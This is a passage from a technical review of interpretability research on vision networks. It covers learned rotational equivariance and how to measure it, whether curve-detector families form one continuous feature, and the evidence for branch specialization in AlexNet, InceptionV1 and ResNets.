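To see whether a network could exploit this, they trained a small one with built-in rotational symmetry to tell an image from its rotated copy. It succeeded perfectly with an image 32 pixels wide and failed with one 33 pixels wide. Ordinary training can also reduce equivariance. In a ResNet18 with built-in rotations, the last stage had a higher equivariance error after training on ImageNet than it had with random weights.

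The table gives accuracy on upright test images and average accuracy over four rotations. The networks were trained without rotated images. The approximate and exact versions differ only in input size.

| Network | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, four rotations | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotations | 93.2% | 52.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Built-in, approximate | 94.8% | 79.2% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
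| Built-in, exact | 93.4% | 93.4% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the approximate network used its extra freedom to become more accurate on upright images, at a large cost on rotated ones.

Ordinary networks have the same problem with flips. An image 224 pixels wide can be halved five times without a remainder, so every stride-2 layer of a ResNet50 receives a map of even width and samples it off-centre. Bökman and Kahl found that flipping all the filters of one such network lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%. A network trained on images 225 pixels wide had an accuracy of 76.4% with or without flipped filters, and its output changed less under flips (0.162 instead of 0.228).

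Bökman and Kahl write that the larger image also lowers the barrier. In their figures, the barrier fell for a network trained with the invariance loss and for a self-supervised one, but rose from 0.038 to 0.056 for the standard supervised network. The two standard networks came from different training runs, so the larger image may not have caused the rise.

### Measures that need no assumed map

To undo a transformation on a hidden layer, a researcher has to know how that layer should transform. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that a wrong assumption can badly distort the result. In one comparison, a version of the Lie derivative measure ranked an exactly equivariant network last and an untrained network first. This problem affects hidden layers and outputs that rotate, but not the comparison of 410 classifiers, because class scores should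 stay the same.

Their alternative starts from the fact that if a layer is equivariant, its responses to an original image and to a rotated one must determine each other. Normalized mutual information tests this:

NMI(Y, Y′) = 2 · I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

Y and Y′ are the two responses, H is the uncertainty about one of them, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Schlesinger and colleagues applied two filters to all 65,536 possible 4×4 images made from two brightness values. A filter that treats all four directions alike scored 1 for every rotation by a multiple of 90°. A vertical-edge filter scored 0.195 for 90° but 1 for 180°, because a 180° rotation only changes the sign of its response.

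A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 does not establish it, because any layer that preserves all the information in the image gets a perfect score, however disordered its responses are. Lenc and Vedaldi avoided this trivial case by requiring a simple map.

Mutual information is also impractical for large layers, so Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA) there. For a set of images, they tabulate how similar each pair of responses is, do the same for the rotated images, and compare the two centred tables K and K′:

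CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖K′‖)

Reordering a layer's channels does not change the similarities that CKA compares, so a layer with exact rotated families scores 1. Training on transformed data raised the final layer's score on most of the tasks tested, though not on adding colour to images. However, aliasing barely changes CKA. Downsampling a map raised its true equivariance error by 62%, while CKA stayed at about 0.999. CKA is therefore useful for detecting large failures of equivariance, but poor at detecting the small errors that Gruver and colleagues studied.

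### Symmetry without copied channels

Transformers can learn symmetries through attention, an operation that updates each element of the input using a weighted average over all elements. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify 3D shapes given as sets of points. The networks learned translation, rotation and scaling from few transformed examples. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and transformations that change angles were harder still.

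The trained networks' attention weights barely changed when the shapes were rotated. These weights depend on comparisons xᵢᵀBxⱼ between pairs of points, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, each comparison is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which rotation leaves unchanged.

For translation, most of the attention went to a single landmark point, and the attention output tended to oppose the original coordinates, as expected if the network subtracts the landmark's position from every other point, which cancels any shift. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues removed the connections that carry the original coordinates past the attention step, a reduced version of the network could no longer be both accurate and invariant.

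A search for transformed twins could miss mechanisms like these, which may partly explain why vision transformers can score low on channel equivariance but high on output equivariance. The evidence is indirect because the experiments used point sets and very small networks, and the researchers have not yet tested the mechanisms by intervening on them in full networks.

### Rotations in turbulent flow

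Convolutional networks can become more equivariant to rotation without training on deliberately rotated data. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reconstruct a detailed three-dimensional flow from a coarse version. In a channel between two walls, the flow near a wall has strongly preferred directions, while eddies in the middle point in more varied directions. The researchers measured the average size of f(g·x) − g·f(x) over the 24 rotations of a cube, which map the grid onto itself and so need no interpolation.

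| Training data and method | Error on flow in the middle | Error on flow near the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, no added rotations | 0.0034 | 0.0080 |
| Near the wall, no added rotations | 0.0085 | 0.017 |
| Middle, rotated examples added | 0.0020 | 0.0046 |
| Near the wall, rotated examples added | 0.0028 | 0.0055 |

Without added rotations, the network trained on the middle of the channel had less than half the error of the other network on both kinds of flow. The difference therefore comes from the training data, not from one flow being harder to reconstruct. More training examples also reduced the error, especially for flow from the middle. A network with built-in rotations had errors below 0.0001 and reconstructed unfamiliar flows at least as accurately as the others, with about one-seventh as many weights.

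These results fit the small-patch explanation for the rotated families in image classifiers. But McConkey and colleagues measured only the output, so their measurements don't show whether the turbulence networks contain families of rotated channels.

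## Whether a family is many features or one continuous feature

A curve can have any orientation, but mixed3b has only ten channels that each clearly specialize in curves at a single angle. These could be ten separate features or ten samples of one feature that varies continuously with the angle. Since 2024, researchers have moved towards the continuous interpretation, partly because of new evidence and partly because they have built tools that can represent continuous features.

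### What each reading predicts

| | Separate detectors | One continuous feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between the known angles | The network has no feature for curves at those angles | The network represents those angles, but no single channel prefers them |
| Number of features found | Stops rising once a search has found them all | Depends on the search method and its settings |
| Activity halfway between two neighbours | A mixture of two features | A curve at the angle in between |

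The two readings are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The activations of mixed3b at one position form a vector of 480 numbers. As a curve turns through 360°, this vector traces a closed loop. Ten detectors with overlapping, bell-shaped tuning curves also produce a loop.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter criterion, calling a multidimensional feature irreducible if it does not split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A perfect circle with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) is irreducible, because both coordinates are non-zero at almost every angle, and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Ten detectors that never responded to the same curve would split into ten parts. The real curve detectors fall between these cases, since neighbouring detectors respond to some of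 the same curves and distant ones do not.

Researchers often call a continuous feature of this kind a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the word is used partly by convention and partly in the hope that it is accurate, and that it is an open problem whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

### Curve detectors in the gaps

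In June 2024, Gorton used the sparse autoencoder for mixed3b's 5×5 branch to examine the gaps, testing it with artificial curves like those in the original study of curve detectors. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched known curve channels. Others responded most strongly at angles that no channel preferred, filling several of the gaps.

Each new detector is a weighted combination of channels, so the network already represented those orientations without devoting a channel to any of them. This rules out the simplest version of the separate-detector view, in which every feature is a channel and the network can't detect orientations that fall between channels. The network could still have many separate curve detectors in superposition.

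Gorton also looked at a channel that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that which curve features the autoencoder finds depends partly on the penalty.

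### Why an autoencoder cuts up a circle

A sparse autoencoder would return separate detectors even if the underlying feature were a perfect circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders only on points from a circle. The training loss kept falling as they added directions and levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of them. Each direction was active on a short arc.

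A little geometry shows why. The autoencoder can only add directions in positive amounts, and it pays a penalty proportional to the sum of those amounts. Suppose that n directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around the circle. A point midway between two neighbours needs equal amounts of both, and for an exact reconstruction the sum is

1 / cos(180°/n)

The penalty is 1.41 with four directions, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. Adding directions always reduces it, but by less each time. A larger dictionary would therefore be expected to find more curve detectors if the feature is continuous, so finding them does not show that the network has that many separate features.

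The result changes if the feature varies in strength as well as angle. When Michaud and colleagues drew points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, or four in two dimensions. This is probably because a fixed threshold no longer corresponds to a fixed arc. A direction with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26° of its preferred angle for points at distance 1, but within 63° for points at distance 2. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic. Curves in photographs do vary in strength, so a plain circle does not fully explain why Gorton found so many detectors.

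Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 directions on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the directions were almost parallel to their nearest neighbour, as they would be if many of them shared one continuous feature. But duplicate directions would also be almost parallel, and the penalty does little to discourage them, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

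Bhalla and colleagues describe two clean ways for an autoencoder to represent a continuous feature. A small, fixed group of directions can span the whole feature, or many directions can each cover one region of it, which they call tiling. In practice they mostly found a fragmented mixture of the two. On artificial data with known manifolds, the outcome depended on how many directions could be active at once. Compact groups were most common when this limit was about four, and higher limits produced many redundant directions.

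They point out that one continuous feature has many equally good tilings, so autoencoders trained from different random starting points may return different ones. Repeated training runs could therefore test the curve family. The detectors should appear at the same angles in every run if they are separate features, and at different angles if they tile one continuous feature. Gorton does not report this comparison.

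### Group crosscoders

An ordinary autoencoder does not record which of its features are rotated copies of one another. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds that information into the training. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several related sets of activations at once. Crosscoders were originally meant to compare different layers or models, but a group crosscoder compares activations for transformed versions of one image.

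The procedure for mixed3b was:

1. Rotate the image to 16 angles, 22.5° apart, and add a mirrored version of each, for 32 versions in all.
2. Run every version through InceptionV1 and record the activations at the place where the same part of the image has ended up. Gorton took ten such places per image, favouring strong activations and avoiding the edges.
3. Join the 32 lists of activations into one long list. With 480 channels, it has 15,360 entries.
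4. Train the crosscoder to predict the whole list from the activations for the original image alone.

In symbols, with x₀ for the original activations and x̂ for the predicted list,

f(x₀) = ReLU(W_e · x₀ + b_e), x̂ = W_d · f(x₀) + b_d

Each feature therefore has a vector d made up of 32 blocks, one for each transformation. The blocks record how the layer responds when the thing that the feature detects turns or flips. To rotate a feature, Gorton shifts its blocks around the circle. To reflect it, Gorton swaps the rotated half with the mirrored half and reverses the order of the rotations. The similarity of features i and j is then the best match over all 32 possibilities:

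S(i, j) = max over g of cos(d_i, g · d_j)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A two-dimensional map of these similarities showed distinct clusters, and they largely matched the families that people had identified by hand. Some clusters had further structure inside them. In the cluster of divots and corners, for example, features ranged from angular to curved. A map of features from an ordinary autoencoder also had some order within families, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

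The method partly guarantees this result, because taking the maximum over rotations removes most of the distance between rotated copies. Two curve features at different angles will land close together if one is a rotated copy of the other. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is also uneven, because Gorton compared its features without rotating them. The clearer families could therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder. Gorton had earlier worked on a version that applied the same reordering to ordinary autoencoder features, but published no results from it.

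Gorton compared the blocks within a single feature's vector to see which rotations leave the response unchanged. For curve features, the blocks matched only after a full 360°, while for a line feature they also matched after 180°. The training does not specify these periods, and they agree with the ones that Olah and colleagues had assigned by eye. The published comparison covers only three features.

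Group crosscoders cannot show whether orientation is continuous, because the 16 angles are built into their design. Two curve features 10° apart would never line up exactly under rotations in steps of 22.5°, whether the family is many features or one continuous feature.

### A single block for every orientation

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks, which are small sets of directions that switch on and off together. They call the method a block-sparse featurizer. In the version that they applied to InceptionV1's curves, the code for block g is

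z_g = γ · x · D_gᵀ

Here x is the activation vector, the rows of D_g are 16 perpendicular directions of length 1, and γ is a scale shared by all blocks. The featurizer keeps only the blocks with the longest codes z_g and adds up their contributions z_g · D_g. The length of z_g measures how strongly a feature is present, and its 16 coordinates describe which version of the feature it is. The coordinates can be negative, so two of them are enough to represent a whole circle.

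One block remained active for artificial curves at every orientation and reconstructed the loop as a single connected region. Individual channels and autoencoder features each covered only a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network.

The block could have represented orientation with just two of its dimensions. To find out how many it used, Fel and colleagues wrote its contribution at orientation θ as a sum of waves:

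m(θ) = m₀ + a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ + …

The a's and b's are fixed vectors in activation space. The terms in θ form the first harmonic, those in 2θ form the second, and so on. As θ makes one full turn, the first harmonic goes around its loop once and the second goes around its loop twice. The table gives the coordinates for three orientations.

| Orientation θ | cos θ | sin θ | cos 2θ | sin 2θ |
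|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 210° | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The curves at 30° and 210° are half a turn apart. Their first-harmonic coordinates have opposite signs, but their second-harmonic coordinates are identical, because

cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos 2θ

and the same is true of the sine. The second harmonic can tell a curve from one at right angles to it, but not from its own 180° rotation. In the same way, the third harmonic cannot detect a rotation by 120°.

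The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Since each harmonic needs two dimensions, the curve feature substantially occupies at least six. This might explain why autoencoders find more than four curve detectors. Six dimensions would take about twelve directions, at two per dimension. But Michaud and colleagues derived that ratio from spheres and were unsure what would happen with a feature that ripples through many dimensions.

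### What the harmonics establish

Any response to a rotating curve is a sum of harmonics, so some power in the higher ones means little by itself. As a control, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried 0.04% each, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for real activations. In the network's raw response, before the block processed it, the first three harmonics carried 43.6%, 25.9% and 16.8%. The higher harmonics are therefore real, and if anything the block reduces their share.

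The control rules out noise, but it doesn't rule out a set of separate detectors. If every detector has the same bell-shaped tuning curve, centred on a different angle, then moving the centre changes the phase of each harmonic but not its size. The variance of the whole family is therefore divided among the harmonics in the same proportions as the variance of any one detector. For a bell with a standard deviation of 25°, a plausible width chosen for illustration, the first three harmonics carry 54%, 30% and 12% of the variance. Narrower tuning would shift more of it to higher harmonics. The measured harmonics roughly match those expected from the curve detectors that researchers had described six years earlier.

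Finding one block for all orientations also does not prove that the network has one continuous feature. Ten separate detectors span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block has room for all of them. Neighbouring detectors are often active together, which makes the featurizer more likely to put them in the same block. Fel and colleagues tested their method on artificial sums of known manifolds, where the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each feature's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. This is good evidence that blocks recover continuous features when they exist. But the artificial data did not include a ring of separate, overlapping detectors, so the test does not show whether the method would keep such detectors separate or merge them into one block.

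Counting the bits needed to describe the activations is a fairer way to choose between directions and blocks. Naming one active block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while naming two active directions out of 2,000 takes about 21. But larger blocks need more coordinates when they are active, which adds bits. On DINOv3, a recent vision transformer trained without labels, Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions with blocks of about two to four directions. They do not report the same calculation for InceptionV1.

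### Ten channels and one loop

The continuous feature does not replace the family of channels, because the ten curve detectors are actual parts of the network. Each has its own incoming weights and ReLU, and the next layer has separate weights for each. It is reasonable to call the number of autoencoder features an artefact, but that argument does not apply to the channels. The ReLU also prevents a simple two-channel version with cos θ and sin θ, as it does for the image gradient.

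The loop describes what the channels represent jointly. Ten evenly spaced detectors can distinguish the first four harmonics, just as ten evenly spaced samples can distinguish waves of up to four cycles. In InceptionV1's raw response to curves, the first four harmonics carry about 94% of the variance. If they carried all of it, the ten activations would determine the response at every angle in between. Rotating the curve by 36° would reorder the activations, and rotating it by 10° would multiply them by a fixed matrix. The family would then be equivariant to every rotation, not just multiples of 36°. Real curve detectors are unevenly spaced, so they only approximate this.

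Interpolation is the prediction with the least evidence. Averaging the activations for two curves 36° apart gives a point inside the loop. The first harmonic keeps 95% of its size, the second 81% and the third 59%, so the average resembles an intermediate curve with a less definite orientation. A proper test would move the activations along the loop and check whether the circle detectors of mixed4a respond as they do to a real curve at the intermediate angle. Bhalla and colleagues did something similar in a language model, where moving between the representations of Wednesday and Thursday changed the predicted words smoothly. Fel and colleagues report measurements of the block for InceptionV1's curves, but no interventions of this kind.

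### Curve detectors and the 180° period

Fel and colleagues also say that Olah and colleagues found certain families of curve detectors that repeat after 180° instead of 360°, and they suggest that these neurons read the second harmonic. The 2020 article on equivariance describes no such family. It lists curve detectors among the features that repeat only after a full turn, and its examples of features with a 180° period include edge and line detectors. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun repeat the claim but credit it to a different 2020 article, an overview of InceptionV1's early layers.

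Some curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a come closer to the description, because they also respond weakly to curves at the opposite orientation. But their two peaks are unequal, so their response repeats only after a full turn. A unit that depended only on the second harmonic would respond equally to a curve and to its 180° rotation. Line detectors do have a 180° period, because a line looks the same after a half turn. They might still align with the second-harmonic directions of the curve block, but Fel and colleagues do not report making this straightforward comparison.

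## Branch specialization and the evidence for it

Reordering the channels of an ordinary convolutional layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. In a layer with branches, this is true only of reordering within a branch, because channels in different branches have different connections. It is therefore meaningful to ask which features each branch contains. In several networks, researchers have found features of one type grouped in the same branch, although nobody assigned them to it.

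### What counts as a branch

Branches are separate only temporarily. In the Inception block mixed3b, for example, the 5×5 convolution takes input from the 32 channels of its own 1×1 reduction, but not from the 128 channels that feed the 3×3 convolution in another branch. The next block receives the output of all four branches.

A branch specializes when it has a much larger share of some type of feature than of the layer's units. If training distributed curve detectors among the branches at random, a branch with 20% of the layer's units would have about 20% of the curve detectors.

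Separate parts of a network do not always specialize. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained a small network with two modules of 25 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The correct answer also depended on whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even), so the modules needed to share only about one bit of information. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, a standard measure of modularity is

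Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With 11% of the connections, Q is 0.4. Béna and Goodman consider networks with Q above 0.4 very modular, but they found only weak specialization until almost no connections remained. Branch specialization therefore has to be measured in each network.

### Specialization without a router

Branches resemble the experts in a mixture of experts, a design common in large language models. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied a model in which each such layer has 128 experts. For every token (a word or part of a word), a component called the router selects eight of them, and the layer outputs a weighted sum:

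y = Σ_j g_j · u_j

Here u_j is the output of expert j, and g_j is the weight the router assigns to that output, which is zero for the 120 experts the router doesn't select. An expert can specialize because it receives only some of the inputs.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes an image classifier with a router that sends images to groups of neurons, whose activity comes to correlate with particular classes.

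The branches of an Inception block specialize in different types of feature, but all four process every position of every image, with no router to choose between them. A branch full of curve detectors still runs on a photograph without curves, but its output is low.

Branches can also specialize even when their kernel sizes are the same. In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) trained 16 small networks together on CIFAR-10 as branches whose outputs were summed. The branches had the same architecture but different random starting weights. After training, some contributed mainly to certain classes, while others produced almost no output for any image. Branches also differed within a class. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about pictures of their whole bodies.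 This experiment measured each branch's contribution to the class scores, whereas the work on InceptionV1 examines the hidden features inside each branch.

### In what sense residual blocks are branches

Residual networks, or ResNets, do not look branched. Each block adds its output to its input, so two blocks compute

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

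y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The two blocks now appear as separate terms in one sum. *Branch Specialization* therefore suggests that residual blocks are, to some extent, parallel branches that can specialize. But the input to f₂ includes the first block's contribution, f₁(y₀), so the blocks are parallel only to the extent that f₂ would give much the same output without it.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* by deleting one block at a time from a trained 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. Deleting blocks that shrink the feature map had a modest effect on accuracy, and deleting the others had no noticeable effect. When they deleted any single layer from VGG, which has no shortcut connections, accuracy fell to chance.

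Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, switched the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 on and off in all 256 combinations. This allowed them to measure interactions, meaning effects that appear only when several blocks are on together. For two blocks, the interaction is

v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂ + v₀

where v₁₂ is a class score with both blocks on, v₁ and v₂ are the scores with only one on, and v₀ is the score with neither. Suppose that v₀ is 2, v₁ is 3, v₂ is 4 and v₁₂ is 8. The first block alone adds 1 and the second adds 2, so two fully parallel blocks would give 5, and the interaction is 3.

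If all eight blocks were parallel in this sense, every interaction would be zero. Yan and colleagues found that the individual effects of blocks and the interactions of two or three blocks made up only about 14% of the total, measured by squared size. Interactions among five blocks had the largest share, as did interactions among ten blocks in a ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Veit and colleagues usually left most of a much deeper network intact, while many of the combinations in the later study removed half of the blocks or more. *Branch Specialization* reports that residual blocks typically specialize in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, and suggests that a block's exact position matters less there. Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34 does not show such a trend, since the peak was at five-eighths of the blocks in both. *Branch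 Specialization* also gives no feature counts for residual blocks, so the evidence for specialization comes mainly from networks with explicit branches.

Yan and colleagues describe their ResNets as doing a kind of soft routing, because the most important combinations of blocks differ somewhat from class to class. This finding shows how much each block matters for an image, but not which features the block contains.

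### The two halves of AlexNet

The earliest known example of branch specialization comes from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network was too large for one graphics card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the channels on each of two cards and let the cards communicate only at certain layers. In the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers, each half takes input only from the channels on its own card, while the third layer takes input from the channels on both.

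The first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels, 48 on each card. They act directly on the red, green and blue values of the image, so their weights can be viewed as small colour pictures. On one card, the filters were mostly insensitive to colour, and many were black-and-white Gabor filters at various angles. On the other, most were sensitive to colour and responded to broad patches instead of fine detail. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this division in every training run, although the two cards sometimes swapped roles.

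Both cards receive the same whole image, but each filter in the second layer can combine only the 48 channels on its own card. If it could combine all 96, it would not matter which card held a given first-layer filter. Krizhevsky and colleagues accordingly attribute the division to the restricted connections.

AlexNet also lacks the main complication in InceptionV1, because both halves have the same number of filters and the same kernel sizes. The description is qualitative, using "largely" instead of a count, but it is easy to check against the published picture of all 96 filters.

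The pattern is less clear deeper in the network. *Branch Specialization* used feature visualization to show that the division continues in the second layer. In later layers, its authors saw dozens of small clusters of related units, each in one half, but found it hard to be confident that these were more than noise. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* describes a modified AlexNet that keeps the two halves apart through all five convolutional layers. Again, one half became selective for orientation and fine detail, and the other for colour and coarse detail.

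### The 5×5 branches of InceptionV1

*Branch Specialization* found the clearest examples of specialization in deeper layers in the 5×5 branches of InceptionV1. The mixed3a branch specializes in colour, especially in telling colour from black and white. The mixed3b branch contains all of its layer's curve-related features, including curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. It also has disproportionately many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur. The mixed4a branch seems to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the researchers had no full list of that layer's features, so they could not count them.

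| Type of feature | Branch | Units in the branch | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white versus colour | mixed3a_5x5 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | 1.1 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Curve-related | mixed3b_5x5 | 96 of 480 (20%) | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

To calculate how likely these results are by chance, imagine placing the features among the layer's units at random. The first black-and-white-versus-colour detector has a probability of 32/256 of landing in the 5×5 branch. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 places are in the branch, so the probability for the second is 31/255. The probability that all nine land there is the product

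32/256 × 31/255 × 30/254 × … × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 400 million. For the 30 curve-related features, the product has 30 factors:

96/480 × 95/479 × 94/478 × … × 67/451 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

These results agree with the upper limits of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ in *Branch Specialization*.

The article says that clear specialization tends to appear when a branch is only a small part of its layer. It calls the 5×5 branch the smallest, but the pooling branch is equally small in mixed3a and smaller in mixed3b, where it has 64 units. If small size makes specialization visible, the pooling branches should show it too, but the article reports no counts for them.

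### How much the probabilities prove

The calculation assumes that someone fixed the categories before looking at where the units were, but the people who defined them had studied the units closely. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called their families ad hoc and human-defined, and suspected that some were real and others were categories of convenience. They sorted the units using feature visualizations, dataset examples and each unit's connections to the layers before and after it. Those connections depend partly on the branch. A block also joins its branches end to end, so anyone browsing a layer by unit number sees the members of a branch one after another.

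Choosing the best match from many comparisons cannot by itself explain the result for mixed3a. If researchers had compared 50 categories with each of four branches, the probability that at least one of the 200 comparisons would be as extreme by chance would be at most 200 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in two million.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. According to *Curve Detectors*, the ten curve units of mixed3b carry out variants of the same algorithm at different orientations. They need similar inputs, and whatever draws one of them to a branch probably draws the others. Circles, spirals and S-shapes also have much in common with simple curves. If the 30 features amounted to only five independent placements, the probability would be

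(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

With 200 comparisons, the chance of at least one such match could then be as high as 6%. If the nine units of mixed3a amounted to only three independent placements, the probability would be (1/8)³, or 1/512, which is unremarkable after 200 comparisons. The figures of five, three and 200 are only illustrative, but the tiny probabilities depend strongly on treating each unit as a separate piece of evidence.

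Despite this objection, related units did end up together, which is what branch specialization means, and the calculation rules out the possibility that every unit landed in its branch independently of the rest. These results are much weaker evidence that specialization is common, because the counts cover just two groups of related features in two layers of one network. *Branch Specialization* does not report a fairer test, in which people would sort the units without seeing their numbers or weights, and the branches would be revealed only afterward.

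The counts also show only where features are, not what the network would lose if a branch stopped working. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, one of which was to silence a module and see how much worse the network became at recognizing each digit. A similar experiment in InceptionV1 could silence the 5×5 branch of mixed3b and test whether features that depend on curves degrade more than the rest.

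### Branching or kernel size

The specialized branches in InceptionV1 also have the largest kernels. A 5×5 kernel covers more of the outline of a curve or circle at once than a 3×3 kernel does. Curve detectors might therefore gather in the 5×5 branch because its kernel size suits them best, even if information could flow freely between the branches. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on single branches on the assumption that features probably lie in the branch with the most advantageous filter size.

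*Branch Specialization* acknowledges this problem and responds by comparing mixed3a and mixed3b, neighbouring layers with maps of the same size and fairly similar features. If kernel size alone decided where features go, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but the researchers saw neither.

The reply shows that the 5×5 branch does not specialize in the same features in every layer. But the two layers differ too much for a controlled comparison. The 5×5 branch has 32 units and takes 16 reduced channels as input in mixed3a, while in mixed3b it has 96 units and takes 32. The curve detectors also differ, because those in mixed3b build on those in mixed3a and can detect longer arcs. A 3×3 kernel might be large enough for the earlier curves but too small for the later ones. If so, kernel size could still influence where features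 form within each layer, but with different results because the layers detect different features.

Branches can specialize even when their kernels are the same size, as AlexNet and the networks of Brokman and Gilboa show. These results leave open whether the curve detectors of InceptionV1 would still be concentrated in one branch under that condition. Training a version of InceptionV1 with the same kernel size in every branch would settle the question.

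### Counting features instead of channels

In the original counts, each channel is treated as one feature, and a channel always lies entirely in one branch. A feature in superposition is a combination of channels and can extend over several branches, so counting channels may make the division look sharper than it is. Researchers could check this by training a sparse autoencoder on a whole layer. Each feature's direction would have one entry per channel, and these entries would show how much of the feature lies on each branch.

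Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only the 5×5 branch, so all its features, including the additional curve detectors, lie in that branch by construction. The autoencoder therefore cannot show whether curve features extend into the other branches.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on each of the five whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, because Gorton had noticed significant superposition across branches. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, and kept only the 32 most active features at each position. In mixed4b and mixed4c, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch often detected animals in a particular pose or part of the image. In mixed4d, features for parts of animals had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight on the 5×5 branch, while colour features relied heavily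 on the 1×1 branch.

Bozoukov takes this to mean that the 5×5 units represent a majority of animal features. But a feature with a 40% share has most of its weight outside the branch, and the right baseline depends on how one calculates the share. Bozoukov describes the share as part of a feature's total norm, or length, without giving a formula. The 5×5 branch has 64 of the 528 units in mixed4d, so if a feature has equal entries on all 528, the branch accounts for 64/528, or 12%, of the sum of their squares. Length is the square root of that sum, so the branch's part of the vector has √(64/528), or 35%, of the full length.

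The reported shares of 40% to 60% are three to five times the first baseline, but the lowest barely exceeds the second. An even spread is also only a rough standard, because if the channels in one branch are usually more active than those in the others, an autoencoder may give them larger entries even for features in which that branch has no special role.

Bozoukov also concludes that branches with the same kernel size tend to specialize in similar features from layer to layer. This makes the reply about adjacent layers less convincing, since we would expect such consistency if kernel size mattered. A 1×1 window suits colour, which a unit can detect at a single position, and a 5×5 window suits the arrangement of an animal's parts. The colour detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a remain an exception.

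The evidence also consists of selected examples. Bozoukov did not classify every feature in the branches or report how the shares are distributed across all the features of a layer, so it is unclear whether strong concentration in one branch is typical or rare.

Zhuo and colleagues made such a count for their mixture of experts. They trained autoencoders with about a million features on each of three layers and calculated each expert's average share of each feature. In each layer, between 57% and 62% of the features had exactly one expert with a share of at least 20%, whereas an even division among 128 experts would give each less than 1%. Those experts had a router, so the result does not carry over to branches. The calculation would be simpler for InceptionV1, because an Inception block keeps its branches' outputs in separate channels instead of adding them.

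## Why branches specialize and why the same division recurs

An explanation of branch specialization must cover both why features of one type gather in one branch and why the same grouping recurs across networks. Small random differences between branches could grow until one branch takes over a feature, but chance alone would produce a different division in each network.

### The feedback loop

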